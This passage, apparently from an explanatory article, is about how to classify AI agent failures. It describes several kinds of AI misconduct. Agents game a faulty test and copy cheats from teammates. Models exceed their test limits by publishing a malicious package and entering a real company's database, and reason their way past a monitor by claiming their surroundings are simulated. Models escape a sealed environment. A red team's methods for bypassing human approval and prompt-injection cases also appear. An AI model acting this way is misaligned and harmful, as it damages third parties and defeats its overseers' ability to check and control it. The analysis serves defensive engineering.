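The older model's main problem had almost disappeared in the newer one, and the hint that had fixed it now did harm. Most of the newer model's failures came later in the task. With the irrelevant message, it finished only 44% of the tasks, compared with 64% for the older model. The experiment doesn't explain the later failures, but Shao and colleagues had designed the agent around the older models, including a limit of 1,024 tokens per reply, and this may have hampered the newer one. Whatever the cause, a team that had ranked its failures on the older model would have worked on the wrong problem after upgrading.

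### Keeping a list up to date

AdaMAST addresses this decay by revising the list as the system changes. It compares the current taxonomy with recent traces and proposes categories to add, merge or rename. A team can do much the same by hand, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises starting with traces from the team's own system.

Local lists can have gaps too. That guide describes an early taxonomy that omitted the most common failures in the project's own traces, even though public taxonomies already covered related ones. So a team that writes its own list should also check it against a published one.

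### A fair forward test

A fair test of coverage would use failures that happened after the list was written. The researchers would first publish the taxonomy and its rules. Perhaps six months later, people who hadn't worked on the taxonomy would draw a random sample of runs from agents in real use, including agents with new models and tools. They would include runs that apparently succeeded and wouldn't select runs by keyword. The sample should also be much larger than 69. About 300 independent failures would give a 95% chance of including at least one example of a kind that makes up 1% of all failures.

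The annotators would first describe each failure in their own words, as Pitre and colleagues' annotators did. They would see the taxonomy only after that, and would then choose a category or "none of these". At least two annotators would label each failure independently, and the researchers would report how often the annotators agreed that a failure fitted any category and how often they chose the same one.

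The researchers would report coverage separately for fine and broad categories, and count failures assigned to general types as misfits, to show how much of the score comes from breadth. They could also have the annotators apply a crude list of five categories to the same failures. If the crude list scored as high as the detailed one, the detailed list would need another justification, such as helping engineers find the right repair more often. Repeating the test every six months with the same frozen list would show how quickly its coverage falls, and so how often a team needs to revise it.

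## When one category contains several mechanisms

A list that covers every failure can still be of little help to an engineer if one category contains failures that need different repairs. A reasonable working rule is to split such a category. Chillarege and colleagues applied a version of this rule in Orthogonal Defect Classification, where a defect's type describes its repair.

Whether to split a category depends on what the engineer wants to prevent. A limit on calls would control the cost whether the harness or an unhelpful error message keeps the coding agent rerunning its tests. An engineer who cares only about the bill can therefore leave both causes in one category, but one who wants to fix the bug needs to separate them.

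### Failed tool calls

*Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, the Birmingham study behind the list of 65 failure types, uses a failed tool call as its main example. If the agent invented an argument, the developer should look at how it chooses tools and builds requests. If the request was valid but the outside service was unavailable, the developer should check the service and the credentials. If the service returned a malformed reply that the agent didn't check, both the agent and the service need attention.

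The study's largest group of GitHub records contains 771 failures that arose while an agent was acting mid-task. About 61% came from outside the agent and 39% from the agent itself. Failures of outside services make up 41% of the group and misuse of tools 20%, so the group covers more than failed tool calls.

The researchers inspected 50 of these failures and found a visible fix for 17. Ten of the 17 had causes outside the agent, and developers fixed all ten outside the agent. The other seven had causes in the agent. Developers fixed four of those in the agent and three by changing the configuration, framework or documentation. If the cause were unrelated to the location of the fix, all four repairs to the agent would fall among those seven cases only about 1.5% of the time.

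However, the GitHub records often included the fix, so the annotators may have used it to decide where the failure came from. That would produce some of the agreement automatically. A better test would have annotators assign the cause without seeing the fix, then check whether the cause predicts the fix.

Ten of the 1,196 GitHub records have the label "mixed", which seems low. An outage often does damage because the agent has no fallback, and a developer can add one even if they can't repair someone else's service.

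### What lumping costs

Suppose a category contains failures from mechanisms A and B. If A causes a share $w$ of the failures, and a fix removes a share $e_A$ of A's failures and $e_B$ of B's, the category shrinks by

$$w\,e_A + (1-w)\,e_B$$

The table shows how a fix that removes 90% of A's failures and none of B's would affect two teams that each have 100 failures under the same label.

| | A causes 60% | A causes 20% |
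|---|---|---|
| Failures before the fix | 60 from A, 40 from B | 20 from A, 80 from B |
| Failures after the fix | 6 from A, 40 from B | 2 from A, 80 from B |
| Reduction | 54% | 18% |

The second team might read about the first team's success, apply the same fix to what looks like the same problem, and get a third of the benefit. It couldn't predict this result from the label alone. A similar fix would also help the first team much less the second time, because 40 of its 46 remaining failures come from B. Another 90% cut in A's failures would reduce the total by only 12%.

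A fix for one mechanism can also make the other worse. Automatic retries help when a service is down for a moment, but if the agent sent the wrong arguments, retrying only adds failed calls. If the fix in the table increased B's failures by a fifth, the second team's total would fall by 2% instead of 18%.

Estimating the mix takes few cases, although diagnosing each one is hard. A team that diagnosed 50 randomly chosen failures could estimate A's share with a standard error of about seven percentage points, which is enough to tell 60% from 20%.

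### Missing information between agents

When one agent lacks a fact that another had, Cemri and colleagues trace the problem to three MAST modes. Lost history accounts for half of the labels in these modes, ignored input for about a third, and information withholding for the rest. By these figures, a change that prevented 90% of withholding would remove only about 14% of missing-information failures, although the counts for such rare modes are unreliable.

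In one example of withholding, an agent that operates a phone app knows the required username format but doesn't tell the supervising agent. The supervisor keeps failing to log in and never asks why. A developer could make the phone agent report the format or make the supervisor ask after a failed login. Either change might have prevented the failure, so even a fairly specific label can leave more than one possible fix.

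A full trace should usually be enough to separate the three modes. The developer can check whether the first agent sent the fact, and then whether the fact was in the second agent's input when it acted. If the fact was there and the second agent didn't use it, a better message format won't help. The developer can't do the second check with traces that record only the agents' outputs.

Changing one thing and running the system again can also rule out a cause. Cemri and colleagues asked ChatDev to write the word game Wordle with a new word each day, and the program it wrote used a fixed list of words. When they rewrote the request to forbid a fixed list, ChatDev still used one and made new mistakes, so the vague request was not the only problem. They attribute the failure to ChatDev's design, but a model that doesn't follow instructions would produce the same result. Running the same request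 in ChatDev with another model would help distinguish the two explanations.

### Goal hijacking and agent compromise

The first version of Microsoft's taxonomy didn't distinguish how an attacker gets control from what the attacker wants. Microsoft therefore separated goal hijacking, which leaves the agent itself largely intact, from agent compromise.

Suppose an agent is summarising a folder of supplier invoices. In one case, an attacker has altered the agent's stored instructions so that it copies every file to an outside address. In the other, an invoice contains a note saying that a complete summary must include all the suppliers' bank details and be sent to the address below. The bank details leak either way. An engineer would fix the first case by restoring the instructions, changing passwords and finding out how the attacker got in. In the second case, the stored instructions are intact,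 so the engineer should limit what invoice text can make the agent do.

The split therefore passes the test for a team cleaning up after an attack. It is less clearly useful for prevention, because Microsoft's post proposes no measure specifically for goal hijacking. The post's advice to keep trusted instructions separate from retrieved content would help, but it appears under session context contamination and applies to prompt injection in general.

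Microsoft has a stronger case for splitting in a category it left whole, the bypassing of human approval. Its red team did this in three ways:

- It wore people down with requests until they approved without reading. Microsoft recommends monitoring how often the agent asks.
- It exploited systems in which the request for approval was not certain to appear. Fixed rules for when the agent must ask would prevent this.
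- It broke a harmful action into steps that each looked too minor to review. Detecting this requires analysis of the whole session.

A team that did only one of these would still have a "human approval bypass" problem, and might conclude that the fix had failed.

### Why agents copy a cheat

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on how reward hacking spreads among agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one visible test expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade special treatment of the test inputs and told agents to abort and explain if they couldn't finish the task. An agent counted as reward hacking if it wrote code to produce the wrong answer that the test expected.

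Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Other agents worked in teams and could open a record of their teammates' code, with each entry marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat the accepted label as permission, or they may get a method from the record, which shows them code that passes. The first explanation would call for changing the labels, and the second for removing the cheat from the record. Several experiments with the same model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, are relevant to choosing between these explanations.

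| What the agents saw | Agents that cheated |
|---|---|
| An empty record, with no explanation of acceptance | 4 of 68 (6%) |
| An empty record, and a sentence saying that code is accepted if it passes the visible tests | 30 of 68 (44%) |
| A cheat marked as accepted, and the sentence | 81 of 84 (96%) |
| The same record without the accepted and rejected labels | 74 of 84 (88%) |
| The same record without the sentence | 68 of 84 (81%) |
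| A cheat in a record with neither | 54 of 84 (64%) |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected | 59 of 172 (34%) |

Both explanations seem to be right. The sentence about acceptance produced a lot of cheating even when there was no cheat to copy, and showing a cheat without any sign of approval produced even more. (The rows come from different experiments, so small differences between them mean little.) This is a problem for the calculation above, which assumes that each failure has one mechanism. If either permission or a method is enough to cause cheating, it can continue after one of them is removed. That may be why removing the labels lowered cheating only from 96% to 88%.

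A rejected cheat shows an agent both a method and a teammate willing to break the rule, and the experiments don't fully separate the effects of the two. Other mechanisms may also be involved. Among agents that had seen six honest teammates fail the test, but no cheat or approval, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70% compared with 32%), even though the record for that problem was empty. Deleting the cheat from the record might not prevent this.

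How well a fix worked depended on what else the agents had seen. After an honest teammate posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't label the cheat, but 82% did if the record marked it as accepted. Developers who tested warnings only on unlabelled records would greatly overestimate how well they work. In networks of 256 agents where no work was labelled, cheating reached 30% after three more rounds without warnings, and 12% when honest agents posted them.

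Vaid suggests marking code as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and proposes studying whether removing rejected cheats stops the spread. The results also depend on the model, as Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs that exposed it to an accepted cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the results don't show how often cheating spreads in ordinary work.

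Under MAST, nearly all these cases would count as disobeying the task specification. That label is correct, but it doesn't indicate that the word "accepted" in a log file might be part of the problem.

### Splitting hallucination

Researchers have also subdivided hallucination and sycophancy, two well-known failures of language models. The models in these studies answered questions rather than acting as agents, but agent taxonomies often include both terms.

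*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) counts only confident wrong answers as hallucinations and sorts them by repeating the question with different wording, instructions and randomness settings, without adding any information. If the model ever answers correctly, the error is a "semantic illusion", because the model seems to have the knowledge. If it is wrong and confident every time, the error is a "confabulation", which probably requires outside information or retraining to fix. If it is always wrong but sometimes expresses doubt, the error is classified as expressed uncertainty.

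They re-evaluated 14 recent methods for detecting or reducing hallucination and found that methods for correcting errors worked far better on semantic illusions than on confabulations. This is the kind of result the test for splitting is meant to find. But the difference follows partly from the definition, because an error counts as a semantic illusion only if some change of wording or settings has already corrected it.

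Luck is another problem. Suppose a model has no real knowledge of an answer but guesses it 5% of the time. If the guesses are independent, the chance that it is right at least once in 30 attempts is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 79\%$$

Most such errors would count as semantic illusions, even though nothing could be reliably recovered from the model. Kim and colleagues accept that the labels depend on how many versions of the question they try. They recommend about ten, which gives labels that agree well with those from all 30 (kappa of about 0.8). A stricter rule, such as requiring several correct answers, would be safer for someone deciding whether to pay for retraining.

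In a survey of 91 earlier papers, about 15% concluded that models needed outside knowledge, and most of those had never tried rewording the question. Because they didn't separate the mechanisms that could have caused the errors, some of these papers may have recommended a complicated fix where rewording would have worked.

### Splitting sycophancy

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separates two behaviours that people call sycophancy: agreeing with a user's false claim and flattering the user. A model does both if a user says that 18 − 12 is 5 and it replies that the user is brilliant and the answer is 5. The study used only questions that the model could answer correctly when the user made no claim.

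For each behaviour, they averaged the model's internal activity over examples with the behaviour and subtracted the average over examples without it. This gives a direction $w$. They then added a multiple of it to the model's internal state $h$ while the model was answering:

$$h' = h + \alpha w$$

Adding the direction for false agreement made the model agree with more false claims, but hardly changed how often it agreed with true ones or flattered users. The direction for praise had a similarly selective effect. The pattern held in three models. Training a model to flatter users less may therefore not make it correct them more often.

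This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed one behaviour and watched the others. It shows that the model can produce the behaviours separately, but both could still come from training on the ratings of people who like agreement and praise. Changing those ratings might then reduce both. A taxonomy may therefore need two categories for people who edit a model's internal state, but only one for people who control its training.

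It may also be impossible to split a category by mechanism from a trace alone. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed modes of sycophancy in 948 situations. A classifier that read only the model's replies identified the mode 57.8% of the time, while the model's internal activity separated the three perfectly from the 14th layer onwards. Some of that separation may reflect differences between the situations, but an annotator with only the replies would still often have to guess.

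### One incident under five labels

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* disclosed that Claude models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The most worrying case involved Claude Mythos 5, which was asked to find a secret on a fictional company's machine. It was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it access.

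The model read that employees of the fictional company would install a software package that didn't exist yet. It decided to publish a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. It spent most of the session trying to open an account, including looking for a phone number and money to pay for one. Fifteen real systems installed the package. One leaked a security company's credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

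Early on, the model reasoned that publishing to the real registry would be "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it could reach was simulated and treated later signs of a real internet as part of the simulation.

Anthropic itself has classified the incident in two ways, and three of the schemes discussed earlier give further labels.

| Scheme | Label | What an engineer would fix first |
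|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure | The test network and the checks on it |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Biased reasoning and recklessness | The model's training |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | Mixed, because the model and its surroundings both contributed | Both |
| MAST | Failure to ask for clarification (the nearest match) | A way for the model to ask or to stop |
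| STPA | An unsafe command based on a false picture of the system | Clearer signs of which systems are real |

All of these labels are defensible. The MAST label fits loosely because the model worked alone, and "disobey task specification" fits no better because the prompt didn't specify which systems were off limits.

In its second account, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic withdrew part of the first. It had based the July label partly on the model's own statements that the internet was simulated, and had relied on them too heavily. When the researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same tool results one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. But during the incident, the model had clearly described the evidence as real in about 1% of its actions.

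### What changed each model's behaviour

Anthropic also tested possible causes by editing the transcripts and letting the models continue from chosen points. The method is limited because another model supplied some of the tool results and the runs began after much of the work was done. But it shows which edits change a model's behavior, and these differed between incidents that look alike.

Just before Claude Mythos 5 committed to publishing the package, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took the harmful action about as often as before. It stopped using the original route only when it was told explicitly that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22% of runs.

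In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had nearly the same name as its fictional target. The model already described the company as real, so further proof made no difference. It engaged with the company's system in 69% of runs. A notice on the system that access wasn't permitted reduced this to 23%, and a firmer note from the user reduced it to zero.

An internal research model's assigned target had shut down automatically, and the model searched for other targets. When the instructions gave it a command for ending an impossible task, it always quit within four turns of discovering that the target was gone.

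A category such as "agent attacks a real system during a test" would contain all three incidents. The STPA label suggests giving agents clearer signs that a system is real. This would not have helped with Opus 4.7, and would have helped little with Mythos 5 unless the signs were unmistakable. A working way to quit might have prevented the third incident, as well as a fourth in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort but the command failed.

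Anthropic found no single root cause for the behaviour, and the changes described in its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) address several of these causes separately. Testers should confirm that a task can be solved, because agents given an impossible task tend to look elsewhere for a solution. They should also write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment, which may be false. The September assessment reports that a version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises in accepting limits scored 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

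### When a broad category is enough

The same incidents provide the best argument against splitting the category by mechanism. Anthropic believes that none of the four would have happened if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. An engineer who filed them all under "unauthorised network access" and blocked the network would have stopped them without knowing why any of the models acted as it did. In the formula above, a barrier that stops 90% of failures from every mechanism reduces the total by 90%, whatever the mix of mechanisms. Narrow permissions work in the same way, as does restricting an email assistant to the calls in its plan.

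Barriers are usually the right place to start for a team with limited time, but they can fail, and some can't be used everywhere. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw. In a separate incident, the UK's AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. Once a model has outside access, its behavior matters a great deal. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs and its successor, Mythos 5.1, did so in 33%. If isolation failed in one run in a hundred and those rates held, about eight runs per thousand would be harmful with Mythos 5 and three with Mythos 5.1.

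Some barriers are also weak against a particular mechanism. One of Anthropic's monitors read the models' reasoning as well as their actions. It flagged only about 1% of what Mythos 5 did, because the model's claims about a simulation misled the monitor too. Without the reasoning, it flagged about half. A blocked network connection works regardless of what the model claims, which is a good reason to prefer barriers that don't depend on the model's account of itself.

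Splitting a category also lowers agreement and leaves fewer examples in each new category. In the Birmingham study, kappa was only 0.06 to 0.07 lower for a failure's exact type, which had 65 options, than for its source, which had three. However, the team had to rewrite its rules first. Even with only three categories, Beesetty's labels overlapped in half of the failures.

Having less data in each category is a more serious problem. The three most common types account for 570 of the 1,196 GitHub records, which leaves an average of about ten for each of the other 62. If one of those types fell from ten failures to five over equal periods after a fix, the drop could easily be chance. A team with a few hundred failures will learn more from a handful of broad categories, and can save detailed diagnosis for a sample of failures from the category it is about to repair.
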